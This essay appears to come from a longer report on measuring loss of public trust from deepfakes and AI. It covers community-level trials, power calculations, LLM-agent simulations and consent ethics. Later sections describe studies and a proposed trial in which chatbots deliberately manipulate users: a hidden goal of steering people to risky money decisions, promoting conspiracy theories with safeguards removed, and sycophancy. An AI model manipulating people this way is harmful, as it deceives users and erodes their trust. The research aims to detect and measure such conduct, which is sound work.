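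Felton writes about teenagers' mental health but suggests that the same method could help researchers study mass exposure to misinformation and widespread access to generative AI. For example, researchers could give every household in randomly chosen towns a free AI video generator, and later compare trust in recordings there with trust in other towns. The comparison would include the effect on residents who never used the generator but had seen what their neighbours made with it.

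Interference can still make the measured difference too small if people in the other towns hear about the fakes. The method also misses changes in national institutions. Felton gives the example that news outlets may publish more negative stories because those spread well on social media, which affects readers everywhere. If national newspapers stopped using videos from the public because they could not check them, every town in the trial would lose those videos.

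Researchers can measure some of these effects without separate communities if they know who is in contact with whom. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an American experiment in which Facebook let some users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The feature produced about 60,000 extra votes among the users who had it and another 280,000 through their friends. Comparing users with and without the feature would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes. Facebook records online friendships, but doubts about a video may also spread through conversations at work or at home, which no platform records.

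### Varying the share of people exposed

If researchers expose everyone in a town, they cannot tell how much of the change came from people's own exposure and how much from their neighbours'. A two-stage design can separate the two. Researchers first choose at random what share of each community to expose, such as none, a tenth or half, and then choose at random which residents. Hudgens and Halloran showed in 2008 that this design can identify both effects. In *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (2017), Baird, Bohren and colleagues worked out how to make such trials as precise as possible.

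Let *Y*(1, *p*) be the average trust of exposed people in communities where researchers expose a share *p* of residents, and *Y*(0, *p*) the average trust of the unexposed people who live there. *Y*(0, 0) is average trust in communities with no exposure at all. The three effects are then:

Direct effect: *D*(*p*) = *Y*(1, *p*) − *Y*(0, *p*)

Spillover effect: *S*(*p*) = *Y*(0, *p*) − *Y*(0, 0)

Total effect: *T*(*p*) = *p* × *Y*(1, *p*) + (1 − *p*) × *Y*(0, *p*) − *Y*(0, 0)

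The direct effect compares exposed people with their unexposed neighbours. The spillover effect compares those neighbours with people in untouched communities. The total effect is the change in the community's average, and it equals *S*(*p*) + *p* × *D*(*p*). (Hudgens and Halloran call this the "overall" effect and use "total" for *Y*(1, *p*) − *Y*(0, 0), so the terms need care when comparing papers.)

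Suppose that average trust in recordings is 60 out of 100 in communities with no exposure, and that researchers find the following elsewhere:

| Share exposed | Trust of exposed people | Trust of unexposed people | Direct effect | Spillover effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 59 | −4 | −1 | −1.4 |
| 50% | 52 | 56 | −4 | −4 | −6 |

The direct effect is the same in both rows, but the total loss is more than four times as large in the second. If researchers multiplied the direct effect by the share of people exposed, as in the estimate for vaccine stories on Facebook, they would expect average losses of only 0.4 and 2 points. An ordinary trial would not reveal this underestimate, because the usual comparison of averages does not estimate the total effect. *Two-Stage Randomized Experiments* (Imai, 2019) notes that this comparison is still an unbiased estimate of the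 average direct effect when participants influence one another.

The direct effect can even approach zero when the total effect is largest. Baird and colleagues give the example of measles vaccination. When few people are vaccinated, they are much safer than those who are not. When nearly everyone is vaccinated, outbreaks cannot spread, and unvaccinated people are almost as safe as vaccinated ones. A researcher who compared the two groups in a well-vaccinated town might conclude that the vaccine hardly works. Similarly, if everyone in a town talked about a convincing fake for weeks, residents who had watched it and those who had not might end up equally suspicious of video.

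### How many communities a trial needs

Suppose that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a loss of trust of 0.05 standard deviations, roughly the fall for individual outlets in the German newspaper experiment. If they randomize individuals and use the usual 5% significance level, the number of people they need in each group is about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² = 15.68 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 6,270

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

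Randomizing communities takes many more people, because neighbours tend to resemble one another. They may share a local newspaper, a police force and a history, so a second resident of the same town adds less information than a resident of a different town would. Researchers describe this resemblance with the within-community correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if neighbours are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all give the same answer. When researchers expose whole communities of *n* people, the formula that Baird and colleagues derive implies that the required number of people grows by a factor known as the design effect:

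Design effect = 1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*

With 500 people per community and a correlation of only 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98. Each group then needs 6,270 × 10.98 ≈ 69,000 people in 138 communities. The exposed and comparison groups together need 276 communities and 138,000 people.

Researchers could reduce the number of interviews by questioning only some residents of each community:

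| People questioned per community | Design effect | Communities per group | People questioned per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.98 | 249 | 12,450 |
| 500 | 10.98 | 138 | 69,000 |
| 5,000 | 100.98 | 127 | 635,000 |

Questioning 50 people per community instead of 500 cuts the total number of interviews by more than four-fifths, but requires 111 more communities in each group. Going from 500 to 5,000 reduces the number of communities needed in each group by only 11, because beyond a certain point, more interviews in the same town mostly provide information about that town.

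A two-stage trial is even larger. It could compare three groups of communities, in which none, half or all of the residents are exposed. To measure a spillover effect of 0.05 standard deviations, researchers would need about 144 communities of 500 people in each group, or 432 communities in total. If the spillover were half as large, they would need four times as many.

The loss of trust may be larger in a trial of whole communities, which would make it easier to detect. If conversations between neighbours doubled the loss from 0.05 to 0.1 standard deviations, the trial would need only 35 communities per group instead of 138. But researchers have to decide how large to make the trial before they know how much these conversations add to the loss.

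### Randomizing the news of a whole country

Experiments can also use fewer communities by comparing different weeks in a single country. King, Schneer and White (2017) did this in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* with 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments.

For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to publish articles at the same time on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks for which they predicted similar news, and picked one at random for publication. They compared the number of Twitter posts about that policy area in the two weeks. The comparison group was the whole United States in the other week, so the comparison was still valid if Americans who read the articles influenced those who did not.

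On the first day, the articles increased posts about the policy area by 19.4%. Over the week they produced 13,166 extra posts, an increase of about 10% over a normal week. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position. The effects were similar for men and women, for Democrats and Republicans, and across regions.

These results show that a few small outlets can change a national debate, which an experiment on individual readers could not have shown. But King, Schneer and White counted what people posted, not what they believed. The opinions in the posts may have shifted because people changed their minds, or because people who already agreed with the articles became more willing to speak. The experiments also did not measure trust in the news.

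Researchers could adapt the design to measure trust. Outlets could publish accurate stories about deepfakes in randomly chosen weeks, while a polling company asked 1,500 people each week how much they trusted recordings. With 35 pairs of weeks, the number that King, Schneer and White used, that would take 105,000 interviews. The experiment could detect a change of a little under 0.02 standard deviations if nothing else affected trust from one week to the next. Real events would make the estimate less precise.

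This design works best for effects that fade quickly. The extra posts had mostly stopped by the sixth day, so few would have carried over into the next week. If stories about deepfakes lowered trust for months, they would also lower it in any later comparison week, and the measured effect would shrink. The experiments also take a long time to arrange. King, Schneer and White spent nearly five years winning the cooperation of competing outlets.

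### Paying people to leave Facebook

Researchers have studied social media by having individuals stop using it. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who agreed to stop using their accounts for a payment. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stop for the six weeks before the US presidential election. The rest received $25 to stop for only the first of those weeks.

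People who left Facebook came to trust political information there slightly less, by 0.04 standard deviations. Their trust in other news sources did not change. Allcott and colleagues suggest that time away may have made them more aware of how much poor information they had been seeing on Facebook. If so, they became more wary of one source without becoming more distrustful in general.

Participants also answered questions about the election's legitimacy, including whether it was free from fraud and foreign influence. Leaving Facebook or Instagram had no significant effect on these answers, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out changes larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. This is strong evidence that five more weeks on Facebook did little to change an individual user's view of the election.

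The experiment is much weaker evidence about Facebook's effect on the country. People who left Facebook could still hear claims of fraud from television, politicians and friends. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that many users leaving at once could change how people get information and what news outlets cover, but they could not measure this because nearly everyone else stayed.

The length of the experiment also matters. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that someone who stops using a language-learning app for a week will forget very little, even if the app taught them a lot over several years. Similarly, people who lost trust in institutions over years of using social media may not regain it within weeks of leaving. This is called hysteresis, meaning that removing a cause does not necessarily undo its effect.

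An experiment about TikTok shows that studying one person's departure can be misleading. In January 2025, when a US ban on the app seemed likely, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, asked 900 young users how much money they would want to give up another app for four weeks. When participants imagined that only they left TikTok, about as many valued Snapchat less as valued it more. When they imagined a ban that removed everyone, those who valued Snapchat more outnumbered those who valued it less by about 15 percentage points, partly because they expected their friends to move there.

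This result concerns the value of apps, not trust, but the usefulness of a news source can also depend on what other people do. A local newspaper is better at settling arguments if everyone in the town accepts it. Others can still use it that way if one reader stops believing it, but if half the town does, the newspaper becomes less useful even to loyal readers.

Larger experiments of this kind are under way, though they do not focus on trust. CSMaP's *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a trial in which a planned 8,000 or more participants in 23 countries will reduce their time on social media for two weeks during 2026. Its four main outcomes are knowledge of the news, exposure to hostility online, attitudes towards other groups, and well-being.

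### Simulated societies

Simulations cost much less than experiments on towns and don't require deceiving anyone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend simulations, larger units of study, and longer experiments for studying outcomes that depend on how people interact.

In one increasingly common kind of simulation, a language model plays the part of every person. Researchers give each simulated person, or agent, a short biography (for example, a 58-year-old nurse who watches local television and dislikes politicians), a memory of past events and a list of other agents whose posts it can see. In each round, the model receives what has reached each agent and generates that agent's response, such as sharing a video, calling it fake or ignoring it. At the end, the researchers ask all the agents the questions about trust that they would ask people in a survey.

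Researchers could run a simulated society once with 10 fake videos and again with 100, or add warnings, labels and false denials in dozens of combinations. They could also try to create a society in which nobody has heard of deepfakes, which is the comparison missing from experiments on the liar's dividend. This may be difficult because the language model was trained on a great deal of text about deepfakes, so its agents may distrust video even if their biographies give them no reason to.

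The main difficulty is finding out whether the agents behave like people. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed simulations of this kind in 2025 and found that many researchers had relied on their own judgement of whether the agents seemed believable. This is a weak test, because a small error in each agent's behaviour can become a large error in the result. Suppose 10 agents in a large population start to distrust recordings, and each new doubter convinces 0.8 others on average. The distrust eventually reaches about 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50 agents. If real people would convince 0.95 others, it should reach about 10 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 200. A person reading the agents' conversations could hardly notice the difference between 0.8 and 0.95, but the simulation would miss three-quarters of the doubters.

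Comparing a simulation with past experiments is a better test, but the language model may have been trained on the published results, and could reproduce them without being able to predict anything new. It would be more convincing if researchers recorded the simulation's predictions before an experiment. For example, they could use it to predict how many posts a set of unpublished articles would prompt on each day of the following week, and then let news outlets publish the articles, as King, Schneer and White did.

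Researchers have hardly any group experiments on trust to check a simulation against, so a simulation cannot yet replace one, but it could help them plan one. If simulated spillovers were negligible under every plausible assumption about how people talk to each other, a trial of individuals might be enough. If the spillovers varied widely depending on the assumption, researchers would know which assumption to investigate first.

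### Consent and lasting harm

Everyone in Allcott's experiment knew what they had to do and agreed to it. A whole town cannot easily give that kind of consent. If each of 500 residents independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. A mayor or town council could agree on the residents' behalf, but residents who objected could not avoid rumours passed on by their neighbours. In a two-stage trial, researchers specifically want to measure the loss of trust among unexposed residents whose neighbours were exposed.

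Warning residents that researchers are about to circulate fake videos would be more honest, but it would make them suspicious of every video they see, and the trial would then measure the effect of the warning.

In laboratory studies of deception, researchers usually explain the truth to participants at the end. In an experiment on a whole town, they could not find everyone who had heard about a fake from someone else, including relatives who live elsewhere. The explanation might also make matters worse, as the DISARM experiment and the CIA's ruse in Pakistan suggest. Residents who learned that scientists had planted false stories in their local news might stop trusting scientists as well as the news. And if the experiment had made people doubt everything they heard, they would have reason to doubt the explanation too.

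Ethical concerns limit what researchers can test, as they did in the national news experiment that Gary King helped run. The outlets published genuine journalism and kept control over what they printed. Even so, Harvard Magazine's *How news outlets have the power to change conversation* reports that asking journalists to let researchers influence their topics and timing "contradicted any reputable outlet's code of ethics".

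To study false news, King and another group of colleagues randomized individual readers instead of a country. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025), they ran four experiments with 15,232 people in cooperation with Focus Online, a large German news site. Participants saw either true or false news, presented as either the site's own reporting or sponsored content. Whether the news was true or false strongly affected participants' factual knowledge but had almost no short-term effect on their political attitudes.

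The researchers refused to publish fake news outside the experiment. They offered to buy space for an invented story from a major news outlet, which accepted promptly, but they withdrew before paying. Someone without their scruples could have gone ahead, but ethical rules prevent researchers from measuring how such a deception affects the public.

### Randomizing protection

Many of these objections weaken if researchers protect some people from existing fakes instead of creating new ones. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, used this approach for abusive content. They followed 664 people over six weeks and gave randomly chosen users a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments, so nobody had to see anything worse than usual. The study was about mental health and randomized individuals, but researchers could do something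 similar for trust in whole communities.

For example, local newspapers in some towns could attach provenance labels to their pictures and videos, showing where each came from and how it was edited. Other towns could receive a free service that checks suspicious videos and phone calls. If there is not enough money to start the service everywhere at once, researchers can introduce it in a random order, so that every town eventually gets it and the towns still waiting serve as the comparison group.

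A two-stage version would offer the service to only some households in each town. Households without it might still benefit, because a local politician who knows that many voters can check a recording has less to gain from calling it fake. An ordinary trial would miss this benefit, because it would appear in both groups and cancel out when they were compared. The researchers would also need to measure discernment, because otherwise they would count the service as a success even if it made people believe everything.

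The experiments on warnings and labels suggest that protection can also do harm, so researchers would still have to consult the towns and be ready to stop.

The benefit of a protection is also a poor measure of the harm that came before it. Suppose that trust in local video falls from 70 to 60 points over five years as fakes spread, and that labels then raise it to 62. The trial would show that labels raise trust by 2 points. The other 8 points of the decline might have nothing to do with fakes, or fakes might have caused a loss of trust that labels cannot reverse.

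## What could be added to tests of AI models

A developer could learn a lot about trust before releasing a model by adding questions to the trials it already runs. These questions could measure how a conversation with the model affects participants' trust, and how participants react to learning that the model has manipulated someone. Developers could not use the results to estimate how much trust a whole country will lose unless researchers first established that such trials predict what happens outside them.

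### An extended trial

Researchers would randomly assign half of the participants to a conversation in which the model tries to manipulate their view of a minor policy, and the other half to a conversation with the same model about travel. Right afterwards, they would tell a random half of the policy group that the chatbot had manipulated them, and a random half of the travel group that it had manipulated other participants. Everyone else would hear about the manipulation only at the end of the study.

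All participants would then judge whether 40 news items, pictures and recordings were authentic. Half would be fake, so that researchers could separate skill at spotting fakes from a general tendency to call items real or fake. None would concern the policy, so doubts about the chatbot's arguments could not explain the answers. Participants would also rate their trust in this chatbot, other chatbots, newspapers, courts, scientists and most people.

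Finally, they would play a trust game for real money, like the one Glaeser's team used with Harvard students. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants could send any of their 100 points to an AI, which received triple the amount. Someone who sent 60 points and got back 90 of the resulting 180 would finish with 40 + 90 = 130. A test of trust in people should use a human stranger as the partner. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes such a game, in which 802 readers decided how far to trust the writers of short paragraphs. Random assignment should balance generosity and taste for risk across the groups.

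Some invented results show what researchers could learn from the judgements of the 40 items:

| Conversation | What participants learn afterwards | Authentic items accepted | Fake items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | Nothing | 80% | 40% |
| Manipulative | The chatbot manipulated them | 70% | 30% |
| Travel | Nothing | 80% | 40% |
| Travel | The chatbot manipulated other people | 76% | 36% |

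Here, manipulation that people did not know about had no effect on their judgement of other material. Learning that the chatbot had manipulated them made people accept 10 points fewer authentic items and 10 points fewer fakes, so they became more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. If they had rejected more fakes while still accepting 80% of the authentic items, the discovery would have improved their judgement. Hearing only that the chatbot had manipulated others lowered acceptance by 4 points. This result is closest to the critics' concern because it shows a loss of trust among people whom the chatbot never tried to manipulate. It is still a weak imitation of a public scandal, which people hear about repeatedly and discuss with friends.

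The trust ratings and the game would measure how far the distrust spreads. If people who learned of the manipulation rated only this chatbot lower, their distrust would be sensible. If they also trusted newspapers less and sent less money to strangers in the game, that would be generalized distrust.

Four weeks later, participants would repeat the tasks with new items. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements lasted at least two weeks, but a loss of trust may last for a shorter or longer time. People who have lost the most trust may be the least willing to return, so researchers should check whether those who dropped out answered differently the first time from those who returned.

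With about 10,000 participants, as in the Google DeepMind trials, each of the four groups would have about 2,500 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.08 standard deviations between two groups. The loss of trust in individual outlets after the German newspaper's quiz was smaller, about 0.05 standard deviations. The four-week wait would also take up the 20 business days that the EU code sets as a minimum for most tests, so a developer in a hurry might base its decision on the first round of answers alone.

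The trial also leaves some people unaware for a month that a chatbot has manipulated them. Researchers could reduce the harm by correcting any false claims immediately, without revealing that the chatbot had made them on purpose. Asking participants to sign a waiver acknowledging possible deception is fair to them, but it may make every group suspicious from the start. According to the chatbot's instructions in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), each participant had signed such a waiver.

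### Trials that already asked about trust

Two recent trials suggest why it matters whether participants know about the manipulation. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed, belief in the theory rose by 13.7 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it.

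Participants also rated the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7, before and after the conversation. Their trust rose by 0.51 points when the chatbot promoted the conspiracy theory and by 0.37 when it argued against the theory. The difference is small but statistically significant, and trust also rose more after the chatbot promoted a theory in a second experiment with ordinary GPT-4o. No group had a neutral conversation, so part of both increases may come simply from talking with a capable chatbot.

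A rise in trust like this can be a sign of harm. When Costello and colleagues had another AI system check the chatbot's claims, those supporting conspiracy theories averaged 70 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 79 for those against. Participants therefore gained more trust in AI from the less accurate conversations. The researchers suggest that people liked the chatbot better when it supported an idea they already found partly credible. A safety test that counted every rise in trust as good and every fall as bad would have scored the misleading chatbot higher.

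Greater trust does not necessarily make people easier to mislead next time. In these experiments, participants' initial trust in AI did not consistently affect how much the chatbot changed their beliefs. The researchers also measured the rise in trust before telling participants about the deception, so that measurement does not show how they felt about AI once they knew.

The DISARM study, described earlier, provides some evidence on that point. Its chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. Of the 488 participants, 238 saw warnings from the chatbot's third reply onwards. Participants who saw no warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, while those who saw them moved 3.3.

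The warnings also made people trust the chatbot less. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who saw them rated their trust in its good intentions at 3.51, compared with 5.02 for the others. Ratings of how ethical it was fell from 4.59 to 2.81, while ratings of how capable it was fell less, from 5.09 to 4.09. A well-informed person should judge a skilled manipulator in roughly this way, as more capable than ethical or well-intentioned.

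*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also reports attitudes to AI assistants in general. Among people who saw the warnings, agreement that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 to 4.18. Among the others it barely changed, from 4.60 to 4.54, even though they were also told of the manipulation before answering the second time. Repeated warnings during the conversation may have had a stronger effect than one explanation at the end. Losses of trust in AI assistants' competence and honesty did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers asked about trust in other people only at the beginning, so they could not tell whether that trust fell too.

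Lower trust does not always protect people. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its effect on them. Researchers need to measure trust as well as changes in belief and behaviour, because neither measurement can replace the other.

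### Whether a trial predicts what happens outside it

A fall in trust during a trial matters to society mainly if it predicts a fall in public trust. The trial result would then serve as a surrogate measure, which is a quick outcome that researchers measure in place of a slower one. To show that a surrogate works, researchers need several cases in which they know both outcomes, such as ten models whose effects on trust they have measured both in the trial and among the public.

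A developer needs to know whether the trial's questions about trust can predict differences between models. Finding that people who lose trust during the trial also distrust the news a year later would show only that the questions can predict differences between people. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves that either kind of prediction can succeed while the other fails.

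A trial could rank models wrongly. Suppose chatbot A manipulates people so clumsily that participants notice, their trust in AI falls by 4 points, and hardly anyone uses it after release. Chatbot B manipulates so smoothly that participants come to trust AI 2 points more. Millions of people use it for a year, until journalists expose the manipulation and trust collapses. The trial would have rated A as the greater danger. Telling some participants about the manipulation would help researchers learn how people react to exposure, but not predict whether exposure will happen.

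Schultzberg gives an example of a surrogate that failed, using 183 headline tests by the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and Schultzberg compared the change in that rating between two headlines with the change in how often people clicked. Even after a correction for random error, the change in rating explained only 2.3% of the variation in the change in click rate. Under Schultzberg's rule, a headline could be approved without a live test only if its rating improved by 134 points, on a 100-point scale. The ratings were precise, but they measured clarity rather than popularity. Answers to trust questions asked straight after a conversation could also be precise and still be a poor surrogate for the loss of public trust.

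Random error can also hide a real link. In another of Schultzberg's examples, true effects in the test explain 60% of the variation in true effects on users, but imprecise measurements reduce the apparent share to 24%. Since surveys of public trust are imprecise, researchers would need many models or very large samples to tell a weak link from a strong one that was poorly measured.

Even the effect on a single outcome can reverse over time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Facebook showed a random group of users a feed with fewer filters against clickbait and other poor content. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

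Such reversals seem to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues summarize a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, most of whom did not consider reversals a common problem. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. The Netflix result is weaker evidence about trust, because Netflix measured its own users both times, while a manipulation test would have to predict effects on people who never took part. The experts also warned that a surrogate that works for one kind of experiment, such as changes to notifications, may be misleading for another.

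A test that once predicted real effects can stop predicting them. Schultzberg points out that a company that relies on a test stops measuring the real effects of the changes it approves, so it cannot notice if this happens. The remedy is to keep running live experiments on a random sample of the approved changes. For AI models, this means measuring trust after release as well as before. But a company could not ethically release a model that had failed the test just to find out whether the test was right, so the evidence would come mostly from models that passed.

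### Deliberative polls as a standard

Measuring a change in people's views does not show whether the change is healthy. *DeliberationBench* proposes deliberative polls as a standard for judging this. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. If an AI system moves opinion in the same direction as the poll did, its influence is more likely to be acceptable. People who disagree about which policies are right can still use this standard, as long as they agree that the process is fair.

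The researchers compared four earlier polls, covering 65 policy proposals, with conversations between 4,088 Americans and six AI models. Opinion changes after conversations about the proposals correlated with changes in the polls, but changes after conversations about travel did not. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the conversations left it about the same. Overall, the six models' effects did not differ significantly.

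This has an obvious weakness as a test of manipulation, which the researchers acknowledge. Very different processes can move opinion in the same direction, so a chatbot that used invented quotations to win people over to the view the citizens had reached would score well. The score also doesn't measure trust.

The method could be more useful if organisers held a deliberative poll about trust. They could ask citizens how likely an anonymous video is to be genuine, let them study the evidence on fakes, and ask again. Researchers could use the informed answer as a rough estimate of how much trust such videos deserve, and check whether a chatbot moved people towards or away from it. However, the answer could be no more accurate than the evidence, and it would soon be out of date. *DeliberationBench* had to leave out immigration because the relevant facts had changed within a few years, and deepfakes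 are changing faster.

### Tests of repeated conversations

Another proposal is to test people over repeated use of a model, because dependence and misplaced trust may build up over months of conversations that each seem harmless. A user who trusted a chatbot more every day for three weeks and then caught it in a lie could lose much more trust than after a single conversation.

Such tests are feasible. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which participants were to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. At the $14 an hour that the DISARM study paid, having 1,600 people do the same would cost about $52,000 for the conversations alone. A large developer could afford that. Some participants may drop out, however.

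Repetition also does not ensure that a trial predicts what will happen years later. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people often confuse how well users do with AI now and how well they would do after years of practice. Similarly, users may over time become better at spotting manipulation, or more dependent on AI. Even a longer trial leaves out everyone who does not take part.

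### One model or a whole industry

A trial can measure how much trust people lose because of one model, including trust in other companies. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports an experiment with 720 people in which an immoral act by one chatbot made participants think worse of chatbots in general. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a related "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. A developer could measure this in the extended trial by comparing trust in its own chatbot with trust in its competitors' chatbots.

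Other losses cannot be divided among companies. Suppose ten companies offer equally good tools for faking video, and trust in genuine video falls by 10 points because fakes are so easy to make. If one company withdrew its tool, forgers would use the other nine and trust would hardly recover. Measuring each company's effect this way and adding up the results would give a total close to zero, even though the ten tools together caused the entire loss. Somebody therefore has to measure the industry's combined effect directly.

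### Who should measure the combined effect

Developers have the best data on use because they know how many people use each version of a model and what they ask it. They could also withhold a new feature from a random group of users for a year. Large online platforms already run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and at least seven have run experiments lasting three months or longer. But a developer would also need data on its competitors' users and on people who use no AI at all, and it has little reason to publish bad news about its own product.

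Governments could fill some of these gaps. A national statistics office could afford surveys of about 16,000 people, the number needed to detect a small change, and a law could require every company to report its release dates, user numbers by region and known cases of manipulation. But the surveys would need to measure trust in government, and people who distrust the government may refuse to answer or disbelieve the results. Ministers may also not want the surveys to include that question.

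Independent researchers could ask people who use each model, and people who use none, the same questions and publish whatever they find. Companies would need to provide user numbers and keep old versions of their models available so that results could be checked later. Independent researchers rarely have the means to do this now. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 trials with experts, and most of the trials were about how AI affects people's performance. The median number of participants was 110. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about half a standard deviation or larger. Three of the trials will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons.

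The most practical arrangement would be for developers to run the extended trial on their own models, an independent body to survey the public, and governments to make companies share the data. The trial and the survey should use the same trust questions. Otherwise nobody could compare a model's effect in the trial with what happened after its release, or check whether the trial predicts a loss of public trust.
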